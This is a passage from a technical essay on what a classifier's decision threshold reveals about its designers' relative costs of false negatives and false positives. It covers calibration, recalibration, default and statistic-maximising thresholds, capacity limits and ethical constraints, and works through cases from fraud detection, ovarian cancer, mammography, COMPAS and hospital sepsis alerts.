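$$r = \frac{\pi\,\Delta Se}{\pi\,\Delta Se + (1-\pi)\,\Delta Sp}.$$

The formula does not use the scores themselves, so it works for any score that ranks cases, whether or not anyone meant it as a probability.

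*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for ADNEX, a model that uses ultrasound findings, a blood marker and a few other facts about the patient to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In the paper's data, 41 per cent of the women had cancer, and a threshold of 31 per cent misclassified the fewest women. Choosing the threshold this way treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. But someone who saw only the threshold would calculate 0.69/0.31 and conclude that the designer considered a missed cancer 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

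Out of 1,000 such women, 410 have cancer and 590 do not. Raising the threshold from 20 to 31 per cent lowers the sensitivity from 0.93 to 0.88, which misses about 20 more cancers, and raises the specificity from 0.80 to 0.85, which spares about 30 women a false alarm. About 50 women therefore scored between 20 and 31 per cent, and about 41 per cent of them had cancer. The same calculation for neighbouring bands gives these results:

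| Predicted risk | Fall in sensitivity | Rise in specificity | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 22% |
| 20 to 31% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 41% |
| 31 to 50% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 63% |

In all three bands, the cancer rate was higher than the highest score in the band. Not acting on women with scores between 20 and 31 per cent makes sense if the cost ratio is at most 0.59/0.41, or about 1.4. Acting on those with scores between 31 and 50 per cent makes sense if it is at least 0.6. The intended ratio of 1 falls within this range, but 2.2 does not. The example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't test it independently, because a threshold that minimises errors in a dataset will always have event rates below one half just under it and above one half just over it in that dataset.

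The estimates are also rough. Wynants and colleagues round sensitivity and specificity to two decimal places, so a reported change of 0.05 could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.06. With rounding alone, the event rate could be 32 to 51 per cent in the band below the threshold and 56 to 69 per cent in the band above it. Sampling adds about as much uncertainty. The confidence interval for prevalence, 39 to 43 per cent, suggests a sample of around 2,000 women. Only about 100 of them would have scored between 20 and 31 per cent, so the margin of error in that band is about 10 percentage points either way. Rounding and sampling together could account for a ratio of 2.2, although the higher band makes it fairly clear that the model understated the risk.

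The problem is worse at low thresholds. Wynants and colleagues estimate the harms of each outcome and derive a ratio of 16, which gives a threshold of about 6 per cent. Between 6 and 10 per cent, the reported sensitivity falls by 0.01. Because of rounding, the actual fall could be anywhere from 0 to 0.02, so the event rate could be anywhere from 0 to 15 per cent. They also published the individual predictions and outcomes, so anyone who needs a firmer figure can count the women in that range directly.

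Other data suggest that ADNEX's underestimate was not due to chance. *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of IOTA Simple Rules* tested the model on a different group of women who had surgery and found more cancer than predicted at most levels of risk. The calibration intercept and slope it reports imply that slightly more than half of the women with a predicted risk of 31 per cent had cancer. But *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies that tested the model on new patients and found only four that reported calibration. In three of those, the predictions were close to the observed risks, and in the fourth they were slightly too low.

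### Scores that were never probabilities

The same method works for breast screening. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) asked 21 Dutch radiologists to score mammograms from −100 (no suspicion) to 100 (highest suspicion), with scores above 0 for women they wanted to recall for further tests. These scores only rank mammograms by how suspicious they look, so putting the threshold of 0 into the formula would give a meaningless result.

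Van der Waal and colleagues estimate that if radiologists flagged 5 fewer mammograms in every 1,000, they would detect 0.27 fewer cancers. About 5.4 per cent of the mammograms just above the threshold therefore showed cancer. Flagging 5 more would detect another 0.14 cancers, so about 2.8 per cent of those just below the threshold showed cancer. If the radiologists' threshold was the best one, their cost ratio was between about 18 and 35. Among all flagged mammograms, 26 per cent showed cancer, and using that rate instead would have given a ratio of only 2.9. The estimates for mammograms near the threshold rest on only about 11 and 6 cancers among the 40,829 readings.

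Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists' operating point seems optimal, partly because the curve of cancers detected against mammograms flagged bends sharply there. But a sharp bend means the same point is best for a wide range of relative weights on missed cancers and false alarms, so it is weak evidence for any particular weighting.

As the two thresholds get closer together, the method becomes a calculation from the slope of the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. *The VOROS* (2024) proves that two operating points have the same expected cost exactly when the line between them has a particular slope, which depends on how common positives are and how costly each error is. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* proves the matching result for a single point, which can have the lowest expected cost only if the curve has the right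 slope there. If *m* is the slope at the point a designer chose, the implied cost ratio is

$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi\,m}.$$

Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, applied this relation to a mammography trial in which 0.59 per cent of the women had cancer. The slope was close to 1, and a slope of exactly 1 would give a ratio of about 168. Their preferred estimate was 162, but others ranged from 66 to 227, depending on choices such as how they fitted the curve and how long they waited for cancers to appear. The method doesn't require a calibrated score, but it still needs good data near the threshold. Abbey and colleagues also had to assume that the radiologists' operating point was optimal.

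### Recalibrating the score

With enough outcomes, an analyst can convert each score into an estimated event rate and then apply the original formula. The simplest correction multiplies the odds of every score by the same factor, where the odds are the chance that a case is positive divided by the chance that it is not. For the fraud tool, a score of 0.20 has odds of 1 to 4, but the true odds were 1 to 19, so the factor is 4/19. If the same factor applies to all scores, claims with a true 20 per cent chance of fraud score about 0.54, and a manager with a cost ratio of 4 should move the threshold there.

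Correcting every score by the same factor may not be enough to make the scores true probabilities. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts coronary artery damage in Kawasaki disease. The developers had oversampled rare cases during training, and the model predicted about twenty times as many events as occurred. A uniform correction made the predicted and observed totals match, but the model still overstated the highest risks. A threshold in that range would still have given the wrong ratio.

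Logistic recalibration also stretches or compresses the differences between scores. A more flexible method, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the event rate among cases with similar scores while keeping the cases in order. In *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia*, Belani (2009) used it on software that estimated whether an edit was vandalism. To check the result, Belani sorted edits into ten bins by score and compared each bin's average score with its share of vandalism edits.

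Belani then compared the formula with the threshold that gave the lowest loss in practice. When wrongly flagging a good edit was four times as bad as missing vandalism, the formula gave 0.80 and the best threshold in the data was 0.808. The two differed more at extreme ratios. When a wrong flag was more than 30 times as bad, the best threshold in the data was 1, which makes the software useless, while the formula gave about 0.97. Recalibrated scores are therefore least trustworthy near 0 and 1, where a small error in the event rate also changes the ratio most.

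Recalibrating a score without adjusting the threshold can change a system's trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024), Liou, Scott and colleagues studied software that five New York hospitals used to decide which patients a dietitian should assess. The software overstated the risk of malnutrition. Logistic recalibration corrected most of this, but the share of malnourished patients that the software flagged fell from 75 to 35 per cent, while specificity rose from 74 to 93 per cent. Liou and colleagues suggest that lowering the threshold would restore some of the lost sensitivity.

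About 23 per cent of the patients were malnourished. If the recalibration did not change the order in which patients were ranked, about 39 per cent of those who lost their flags were malnourished. Flagging these patients makes sense if missing a malnourished patient is more than 1.6 times as bad as a needless assessment, but not if it is less. A hospital that wanted to keep its old decisions would have to lower its threshold, and an observer would be wrong to interpret the lower threshold as a change in the hospital's priorities.

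### What the designer believed about the score

The threshold of 0.20 in the fraud tool's settings is evidence of what its manager intended only if the manager believed the score was calibrated. The event rate of 5 per cent describes what the tool does, regardless of what anyone believed.

A manager might read in the supplier's manual that the score is "the probability of fraud", decide that one fraud is worth four needless investigations, and set the threshold at 0.20. This manager's trade-off is 4. If only one in twenty claims scored near 0.20 is fraudulent, the tool's implied ratio is 19, but only because the manager was wrong about the scores. It would be unfair to accuse this manager of caring too little about honest claimants. Another manager, using the same software and threshold, might find this fraud rate in a pilot and decide that it is acceptable. For this manager, 19 is a much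 better estimate of the trade-off, and the 4 calculated from the nominal threshold is meaningless.

Knowing what the designer saw when choosing the threshold is therefore more useful than knowing only the nominal threshold or the event rate. A calibration plot in the project file suggests that the designer knew the event rate. A manual that calls the score a probability, with no sign that anyone checked, supports using the nominal threshold instead. If the designer chose from a table of errors at several thresholds, the event rates between those thresholds are the right evidence, whether or not the designer thought of the score as a probability.

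Often there will be no sign that the designer considered calibration. A hospital that adopted ADNEX based on the published studies would have found little about calibration, since 43 of the 47 studies in Barreñada and colleagues' review didn't report it. An observer can still calculate the ratio implied by the system's behavior, but shouldn't attribute it to the hospital.

A designer who learns the event rate and leaves the threshold alone has, in a sense, made a new decision. Suppose the first manager receives a report that only 5 per cent of borderline claims are fraudulent, and keeps the same threshold for two years. This makes 19 a more plausible estimate of the manager's trade-off, although inertia might explain keeping the threshold equally well.

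### Scores with different event rates for different groups

A score can be calibrated over all cases but not within groups. Suppose half of the claims scored 0.20 come from self-employed people, 30 per cent of whom are committing fraud, and half come from employees, 10 per cent of whom are. The overall fraud rate is 20 per cent and the overall ratio is 4. But the tool behaves as if a missed fraud were about 2.3 times as bad as a needless investigation when the claimant is self-employed, and 9 times as bad when the claimant is an employee, so employees face investigation on weaker grounds.

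The hospital software's scores were too high for everyone, but more so for women than for men. Liou and colleagues report calibration intercepts of −1.49 for women and −0.88 for men. At a score of 0.50, these correspond to event rates of about 18 per cent for women and 29 per cent for men. A threshold of 0.50 would imply a ratio of about 4.4 for women and 2.4 for men. The difference between Black and White patients was much smaller at that score, with event rates of about 26 and 24 per cent. Recalibration removed most of the gap between women and men.

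The hospitals may not have decided that missing malnutrition was worse in women. A single threshold more naturally suggests that the designers meant to treat everyone alike and did not know that the same score meant different things for different patients. The inference changes if they did know. An agency that has seen the separate event rates for employees and the self-employed, and is free to set separate thresholds but still uses one, has at least accepted the difference. If it is not allowed to use employment status, the overall ratio of 4 is the one to consider, for the same reason as when the tool ignored employment records.

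### Outcomes that nobody observes

Because the fraud agency doesn't check the claims it pays, it doesn't know how many of them were fraudulent. It can't calculate the tool's sensitivity, which depends on the total number of frauds, but it can count the frauds among claims that score just above the 0.20 threshold. This count gives only the lower limit on the cost ratio. The simplest way to find the upper limit is to investigate a random sample of claims that score just below the threshold.

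Even the outcomes recorded above the threshold may be wrong. If investigators detect only half of all frauds and find 5 among 100 borderline claims, then 10 are actually fraudulent, and the ratio of legitimate to fraudulent claims is 9 instead of 19.

Doctors often learn whether a tumour was malignant only by removing it. In 43 of the 47 ADNEX studies that Barreñada and colleagues reviewed, all the patients had surgery. The developers also built the model on data from such patients. Surgeons are more likely to operate on tumours that worry them for reasons the model may not include, so at the same score, cancer may be more common among women who have surgery than among those who don't. *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* reduces this problem by including women whose doctors monitored the tumour instead of operating. The researchers classified these tumours from examinations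 about a year later and estimated uncertain outcomes statistically. The Dutch mammography study similarly counted cancers that appeared within two years in women whom the radiologists had not recalled.

### Changes after the designer chose the threshold

A score that was calibrated when the designer chose the threshold may not stay calibrated. Liou and colleagues suggest that the hospital software may have become miscalibrated because the patients had changed since it was developed. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues advise researchers to consider recalibrating a score whenever doing so could make it meaningfully more useful, even if using the score is already better than treating everybody or nobody.

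The event rate at a given score can drift over time. Current data are best for describing how the system behaves now, but an inference about the designer needs data from the time of the choice. Suppose 20 per cent of claims scored 0.20 were fraudulent in 2021, and a manager who knew this chose 0.20 as the threshold. A fall to 5 per cent by 2026 would not change what we can infer about the manager's priorities in 2021.

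Moving a system to a new place has the same effect. In the ADNEX studies suitable for pooling, the share of patients with cancer ranged from 3 to 57 per cent, with a median of 28. Suppose a hospital with 28 per cent prevalence used the threshold of 31 per cent, and that sensitivity and specificity were the same as in Wynants and colleagues' data. About 28 per cent of women in the band below the threshold would have cancer, and 48 per cent of those in the band above it. The range of cost ratios that fit the threshold would move from 0.6–1.4 to about 1.1–2.6. (In practice the two rates would probably change as well, since Barreñada and colleagues found that sensitivity tends to be higher and specificity lower where cancer is more common.)

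Retraining can change the scores much more abruptly. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that predicts what will happen when a simulated robot pushes a cube past an object it must not touch. The system rejects a push if the predicted chance of a hazard is above a threshold. A false positive is rejecting a push that should go ahead, and a false negative is allowing one that should not. The researchers counted a hazard as three times as bad as a successful push was good, and chose the threshold that worked best on a separate set of layouts. For the original model, whose predictions were accurate, that threshold was 0.23, close to the 0.25 that the formula gives for a ratio of 3.

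Shi and colleagues then trained the model further by telling it which of two outcomes was closer to what had happened. They used the Bradley-Terry method to learn from these comparisons, which can reward a model for giving probability to outcomes that never occur. Many of those outcomes were hazards, and the predicted risks rose. When they tuned the threshold again for the same cost ratio, they got 0.46 in one run and 0.42 in another. The formula would turn these into ratios of about 1.2 and 1.4, which would wrongly suggest that the designers had become much less worried about hazards.

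Keeping the old threshold of 0.23 had the opposite effect, making the system more cautious than its designers intended. It wrongly rejected about 13 per cent of pushes, up from 1.7 per cent, and no longer allowed any that it should have rejected. Even so, the designers' trade-off could still be inferred roughly correctly from the old threshold. The size of the effect depended on the simulation. When the researchers removed physically impossible outcomes, the average loss from keeping the old threshold was small.

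Retuning the threshold removed most of the loss, because the retrained model still ranked the pushes well. But retuning required knowing the true outcomes, and developers often use comparisons because they lack those. So if designers left the threshold unchanged after retraining, they may have been satisfied with the new balance of errors, not known it had changed, or lacked the data to correct it.

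## Finding out why the threshold was set where it is

If the fraud tool's score is calibrated, its threshold of 0.20 implies a cost ratio of 4 whether the manager spent a month weighing fraud against distress or copied the number from a neighbouring agency. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs evidence of how the threshold was chosen, such as a supplier's manual or the minutes of a meeting. Some common reasons for choosing a threshold make the implied ratio higher than the designer's own, and others make it lower.

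### Defaults and copied thresholds

A threshold of 0.5 is often a software default that nobody chose. Classifiers in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, label a case positive when its estimated probability is above 0.5, and this cutoff is hard-coded, according to the user guide's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*. A developer who leaves it alone gets the same implied ratio, 1, as one who decided that the two errors were equally bad. The guide warns that the cutoff is unsuitable for most uses. It gives the example of doctors looking for tumours, who would want a much lower threshold because missing a cancer is far worse than doing another test.

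An unusual threshold doesn't prove that anyone compared the harms of different errors either. The library includes a tool that searches for a better threshold, and in one of the guide's examples, using an insurer's own measure of value gives a threshold of about 0.02. But unless the developer specifies a measure, the tool maximises balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A threshold of 0.037 may therefore look carefully chosen when the developer has only accepted a second default.

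Hospitals also take thresholds from their suppliers. The software company Epic sells a tool that warns staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes a county hospital that ran the first version at a threshold of 6, as Epic recommended. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that Epic recommended 25 for an initial evaluation of the second version, and that hospitals choose their own thresholds after testing it locally. The second version's score isn't a probability, and a 25 from one model can't be compared with a 6 from another. Anyone who treated both scores as percentages would calculate that a missed case was considered about 16 times as bad as a false alarm under the first version and 3 times as bad under the second, and might conclude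 that hospitals had become much less worried about missing sepsis.

If anyone weighed missed sepsis against false alarms before choosing 6, it was probably someone at Epic. A hospital has made more of a choice if it tests the recommended threshold on its own patients, looks at the errors and then keeps the threshold. An observer can then use the event rates the hospital saw to infer its trade-off.

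### Thresholds that maximise a statistic

Researchers who develop medical tests often choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The same threshold maximizes Youden's index, which is that sum minus one, and balanced accuracy, which is half the sum.

Suppose a share π of *N* cases are positive. Acting on one more positive raises the sensitivity by 1/(π*N*), and acting on one more negative lowers the specificity by 1/((1 − π)*N*). If a case has probability *p* of being positive, acting on it therefore raises the sum, on average, or leaves it unchanged when

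$$\frac{p}{\pi} \ge \frac{1-p}{1-\pi},$$

which is true whenever *p* is at least π. For a calibrated score, the best threshold is simply the prevalence, and the implied cost ratio is (1 − π)/π. At 2 per cent prevalence the ratio is 49, and at 40 per cent it is 1.5. Two developers who use the same default setting will seem to have very different values if one works on a rare disease and the other on a common one.

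Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, proves the same result in a different way. Youden wrote in 1950 that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives", but Smits shows that this is true only when half the population has the disease. In Smits's example, a test has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups of 120 people, and the index selects the middle of three possible thresholds in both. This choice implies that a missed case is three times as bad as a false alarm in the group where 25 per cent of people are ill, and that a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed case in the group where 75 per cent are ill. Someone who thought the errors equally bad would choose the highest threshold for the first group and the middle one for the second.

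Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who cares less about missing lung cancer in men than in women because more men have it. But the index can give sensible results. A high cost ratio is reasonable when a health service screens for a rare disease, because a positive test may lead only to a doctor's appointment. A low ratio makes more sense when the disease is common among the people tested, because a positive result may lead to surgery. Smits therefore objects only to using the index by default. A designer who used it may agree with the ratio it implies, but the threshold isn't evidence that they do.

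The F1 score, which Washton and Toma used to set their threshold, creates a different problem. With TP, FP and FN now standing for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that for a calibrated score, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the system can achieve. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of cases flagged plus the number of actual positives. Flagging one more case, with probability *p* of being positive, adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*p* to the numerator. This raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1, so *p* must be more than half of it.

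With a calibrated score, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1, so it can't exceed 0.5. Anyone who chooses a threshold this way will therefore seem to think that a missed case is at least as bad as a false alarm. The implied ratio also depends on how good the model is. If the fraud tool's best F1 were 0.4, the threshold would be 0.20 and the ratio 4. If the supplier then raised the best F1 to 0.8, the threshold would rise to 0.40 and the ratio would fall to 1.5, even though only the software had changed.

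The threshold that maximises F1 also depends on the other cases in the batch. Lipton and colleagues point out that a case with a 10 per cent chance of being positive is worth flagging if it has the highest probability in its batch. But if the batch also contains many cases that each have a 50 per cent chance, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the same case is no longer worth flagging. A threshold derived from the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error would be the same in both batches.

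*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a working system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate in the next 12 hours. Its settings contained a threshold of 0.72, described as maximising F1, but the developers admit that "nothing derived it from anything". The formula turns 0.72 into a ratio of 0.39, as if a false alarm were about 2.6 times as bad as missing a patient in danger. At that threshold, the system caught only 12.9 per cent of the hospital stays in which a patient deteriorated.

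The result proved by Lipton and colleagues would have exposed the mistake, because 0.72 is above the maximum of 0.5 for a calibrated score. When the developers calculated the threshold properly, they got 0.153. About 28 per cent of the alerts at that threshold were correct, and the system caught 35 per cent of the periods that preceded a deterioration. These figures give an F1 of about 0.31, half of which is close to 0.153. Correcting the setting raised the implied ratio fourteenfold, to about 5.5.

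When two statistics give the same threshold, their agreement doesn't show that the threshold reflects the costs of errors if neither statistic uses those costs. *A machine learning model for predicting oligoclonal band positivity*, which predicts the result of a spinal fluid test, rejected the usual threshold of 0.5 because it assumes equal costs. The paper then maximised both F1 and Youden's index, got 0.503 each time, and took the agreement as a sign that the threshold wasn't arbitrary. If the score is calibrated, 0.503 implies a cost ratio of 0.99, which is practically the assumption the paper had rejected.

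### Targets and percentile bands

Designers may also choose a threshold to catch a particular share of cases. In *P-WIN deployment*, the developers of an alert for children in intensive care used the threshold that had caught 80 per cent of critical events in earlier data. A regulator might set a similar target, or a company might want to match a competitor's advertised sensitivity.

The implied ratio then depends on how the scores are distributed. The invented set of 10,000 claims contains 690 frauds. A target of 60 per cent leads to a threshold of 0.20, which catches 430 of them, and the ratio is at least 4. A target of 75 per cent leads to a threshold of 0.10, which catches 530, and the ratio is at least 9. To reach 80 per cent, the agency would have to investigate the claims that score 0.02, and the ratio would be at least 49. Raising the target by five percentage points increases the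 ratio so much because the remaining frauds are scattered among 8,000 claims that are nearly all honest. An official who raises the target from 75 to 80 per cent probably doesn't consider a missed fraud five times as bad as before.

Percentile bands depend on the distribution even more directly. COMPAS, a tool that American criminal justice agencies use to assess the risk of reoffending, compares each person with a reference group and reports a score from 1 (the lowest tenth) to 10 (the highest). *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009), a guide from the tool's developer, Northpointe, classes scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The guide's stated reason is that scores of 1 to 4 are below average, 5 to 7 are close to average, and 8 and above are in the top third of the distribution.

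In a study of COMPAS in New York by the state agency DCJS, 16.9, 32.7 and 53.8 per cent of people on probation in the low, medium and high bands were arrested again. Rearrest rates rose with each score, so the rate must have been at least 32.7 per cent at a score of 7 and at most 53.8 per cent at a score of 8. If an agency supervised only high-risk people closely, its implied ratio would be between 0.9 and 2.1. Northpointe's stated reason for the bands does not compare needless supervision with a missed reoffender, though an observer might conclude from this ratio that the designers thought the two were about equally bad.

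The ratio also depends on the reference group. According to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), each agency chooses its own group, such as people in prison or people on probation, and if that group is very violent, a low violence score doesn't necessarily mean a low risk. An agency that switched groups would change who scores 8, and with it the rearrest rate at that score, even if its view of how bad each error is stayed the same.

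But some agencies may have used their judgement. Northpointe advised them to find their own "comfort levels" for each kind of risk. In its experience, rural criminal justice systems tolerated less risk than urban ones. It also expected agencies to set a lower cutoff for violence than for failing to appear in court, and that difference could well reflect a view about how bad each outcome is. The same guide says that staffing may influence how closely an agency supervises people. An agency that discussed violent crime and lowered its cutoff from 8 to 6 has therefore given much better evidence of its priorities than one that kept the standard bands.

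### Limited capacity

An agency with too few investigators will set a higher threshold than its cost ratio requires. If the manager wants to do as little harm as possible but has staff for only a fixed number of investigations, the best plan is to investigate the highest-scoring claims first and stop when that number is reached.

The manager would get the same result by adding a charge of λ to every investigation and making the charge just high enough that the number worth doing matches the staff available. The charge represents the value of a slot, because using it for one claim means leaving another claim unexamined. It applies whether or not the claimant turns out to be honest, so a claim is worth investigating when

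$$p\,C_{FN} \ge (1-p)\,C_{FP} + \lambda.$$

Solving for *p* gives the threshold

$$t = \frac{C_{FP}+\lambda}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}},$$

and putting this threshold into the usual formula gives

$$\frac{1-t}{t} = \frac{C_{FN}-\lambda}{C_{FP}+\lambda}.$$

If the agency has staff to spare, λ is zero and the formula gives the manager's true ratio. Otherwise λ reduces the top of the fraction and increases the bottom, so the implied ratio is only a lower limit on how bad the manager thinks a missed fraud is.

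A manager handling the same 10,000 claims thinks a missed fraud is 10 times as bad as a needless investigation. With unlimited staff, the manager would set the threshold at 1/11, or about 0.09. The next table shows what happens with different numbers of staff. The last column gives the harm that one more investigation would prevent, counting a needless investigation as 1 unit of harm.

| Investigations possible | Lowest score investigated | Ratios that seem to fit | Value of one more slot |
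|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 1 to 4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 4 to 9 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 9 to 49 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.10 | 9 to 49 | 0 |

When the staff doubles and can carry out 2,000 investigations instead of 1,000, the lowest score investigated falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and the ratio at that score rises from 4 to 9. The manager's ratio is 10 in both years, but an observer who compared them might report that the agency had become much less concerned about honest claimants. Doubling the staff again would change nothing, because the remaining claims score only 0.02 and aren't worth investigating at a ratio of 10.

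In the table, with 500 or 1,000 slots, the manager's true ratio of 10 lies above the whole range that seems to fit. The lower end of each range is still a valid lower bound, because a manager trying to minimise harm won't investigate a claim if doing so causes more harm than it prevents, however many staff there are. The upper end is too low because it assumes that the agency chose not to investigate the next group of claims, when it had nobody to investigate them.

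An observer can't correct for this by estimating λ from the scores. With 500 slots, the next claim scores 0.20, so investigating it has a 20 per cent chance of preventing 10 units of harm and an 80 per cent chance of causing 1. The expected net benefit is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 units, but calculating it requires the manager's ratio of 10, which is what the observer is trying to find.

Wynants and colleagues suggest that where waiting lists for specialists are long, false positives may deserve more weight because they delay treatment for patients who need it. But patients who really are ill take up appointments too, which is why λ applies to every case the system acts on.

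Staff at Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, recorded a decision of this kind. Dummett, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice*, describe an alert in two California hospitals that estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours. A working group on "workload and threshold" had to decide how sensitive the alert should be, given the work it would create. Before the launch, staff agreed on a threshold of 8 per cent. At that threshold, they would have to assess about 10 to 12 patients for each one who went on to deteriorate, a workload clinicians found acceptable.

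The formula gives a ratio of 11.5 for a threshold of 8 per cent. If the clinicians would have accepted more alerts with more staff, the true ratio was higher. The alert caught only about a quarter of the patients who deteriorated, but Dummett and colleagues explain that the hospitals kept all their usual ways of calling for help, so a patient the alert missed could still get attention. A false negative in this system therefore means a missing alert, which may do much less harm than leaving a deteriorating patient untreated.

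*From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for another intensive-care alert, recommends agreeing on an alert limit before training the model. In its example, software scores 20 patients six times a day. If staff will tolerate two alerts a day, the software can flag at most 1.7 per cent of the 120 scores. If patients were unusually ill one week, keeping to that limit would mean raising the threshold, which would lower the implied ratio just as more patients needed help.

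*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many alerts. A system that never alerts anyone has an implied cost ratio of zero, as if missing sepsis didn't matter, but the nurses may have had no time to respond.

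A budget is arguably also a choice, but the ministry makes it, probably by comparing fraud investigators with nurses or roads. If the ministry pays for 1,000 investigations when the next thousand would prevent more harm than they cost, it seems to have decided that the frauds they would catch don't matter enough. We can still infer little from the budget about how the ministry compared a missed fraud with a needless investigation, and nothing about how the manager did.

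### Ethical rules

Some designers have strong ethical views that they would not express as a cost ratio. They might promise that no more than a certain number of innocent people will come under suspicion, or that the system will catch some minimum share of cases. Such a rule affects the implied ratio only when it forces the designer to choose a different threshold than they otherwise would.

A binding cap on false positives makes the implied ratio too low. It acts like an extra penalty μ on each false positive, so the formula gives $C_{FN}/(C_{FP}+\mu)$ instead of the designer's $C_{FN}/C_{FP}$. Suppose the fraud agency promises to investigate at most 200 honest claimants from the 10,000 claims. A threshold of 0.20 would affect 570 honest people and a threshold of 0.50 would affect 170, so the agency has to use 0.50. The decisions then seem to fit a ratio between 1 and 4, even if the manager's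 ratio is 10. The manager may be very concerned about fraud and still believe that there are limits to how many innocent people an agency may investigate. An observer who sees only the low ratio might conclude that the agency isn't very concerned about fraud.

A requirement to catch a minimum share of cases has the opposite effect. It works like adding ν to $C_{FN}$, so the formula gives $(C_{FN}+\nu)/C_{FP}$, which is too high. A manager with a ratio of 4 would choose a threshold of 0.20. If the law required the agency to catch 75 per cent of frauds, the same manager might have to lower the threshold to 0.10, and would then seem to have a ratio of at least 9.

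Equalising error rates distorts the ratios for two groups in opposite directions. In the cancer example from Bakalar and colleagues, 26 per cent of the women and 22 per cent of the men have cancer. A hospital with a ratio of 4 would treat everyone whose risk is above 20 per cent. It would miss 22 per cent of the cancers in women but 43 per cent of those in men, because a larger share of the men with cancer are in the low-risk groups. To make these rates more equal, the hospital would have to treat more men, fewer women or both.

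Suppose the hospital keeps its policy for women and starts treating men once their risk reaches one in six. It now misses 14 per cent of the men's cancers, which is closer to the women's rate. Bakalar and colleagues calculated a ratio of 3 for women and 5 for men from this same policy. But a hospital could adopt it while believing that a missed cancer is equally bad for everyone, if it also believed that neither sex should have a much larger share of its cancers missed.

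According to Bakalar and colleagues, equal error rates require, for most score distributions, a higher threshold for the group in which positives are more common and a lower one for the other group. The implied ratio is then too low for the first group and too high for the second.

### Whether a rule's price belongs to its designer

An economist might reply that every binding rule implies a trade-off, even if nobody has stated it. The agency that promised to investigate no more than 200 honest claimants does not investigate the 500 claims that score 0.20. It lets 100 frauds go to spare 400 honest people, or one fraud for every four people spared. Bakalar and colleagues argue similarly that, in content moderation, equal error rates can be justified only by treating harassment as less serious when it comes from the group that produces more of it.

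The arithmetic is correct, and it can be a good reason to reconsider a rule. Whether the ratio of honest people spared to frauds missed is part of the designer's values depends on what the designer does when that ratio changes. Suppose that next year 200 of those 500 claims are fraudulent instead of 100. Keeping the promise now means missing 200 frauds to spare 300 honest people, so the ratio has fallen from 4 to 1.5. A designer who always considered one missed fraud as bad as investigating, say, three honest people would accept the cap in the first year, when 20 per cent of the claims are fraudulent, but would want to lift it in the second, when 40 per cent are. If the agency keeps the cap in both years because it made a promise, it is following a rule, and the ratio changed because fraud increased. If it lifts the cap in the second year, it has shown roughly how many honest people it must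 spare to accept one missed fraud, which is much better evidence of a trade-off than the cap was.

It also matters who made the rule and what they knew. If a minister imposed the cap and the manager only found the threshold that satisfied it, the trade-off isn't the manager's. It is hard to attribute it to the minister either if the minister never saw how many frauds the cap would let through. Even a minister who saw the figures and kept the cap has shown only that the promise seemed worth at least that many frauds, and might have kept it if the number were twice as high.

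### An alert with several recorded reasons

Intermountain Healthcare, a Utah hospital group, left an unusually full record of how it chose a threshold. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes software that messages the charge nurse when an emergency patient may have sepsis. The clinicians had asked for a system that caught 80 per cent of cases with fewer than 15 false alarms a day. In early 2009 they reviewed its overall performance and individual cases from earlier years, and the hospital settled on a threshold of 0.05.

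Brown and colleagues then tested the system on 93,773 emergency visits, of which 352 involved sepsis. They also worked out which thresholds would have met other criteria. The table adds the ratio the formula would give for each threshold.

| Criterion | Threshold | Ratio from the formula | Cases caught | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity as the nurses' own screening | 0.33 | 2 | 54.3% | 3.3 |
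| Same number of false alarms as the nurses | 0.097 | 9 | 70.2% | 6.4 |
| Threshold in use | 0.05 | 19 | 76.4% | 9.6 |
| 80 per cent sensitivity | 0.036 | 27 | 80.1% | 12.0 |
| 15 false alarms a day | 0.026 | 37 | 85.2% | 15.0 |
| Highest sum of sensitivity and specificity | 0.017 | 58 | 89.2% | 20.3 |

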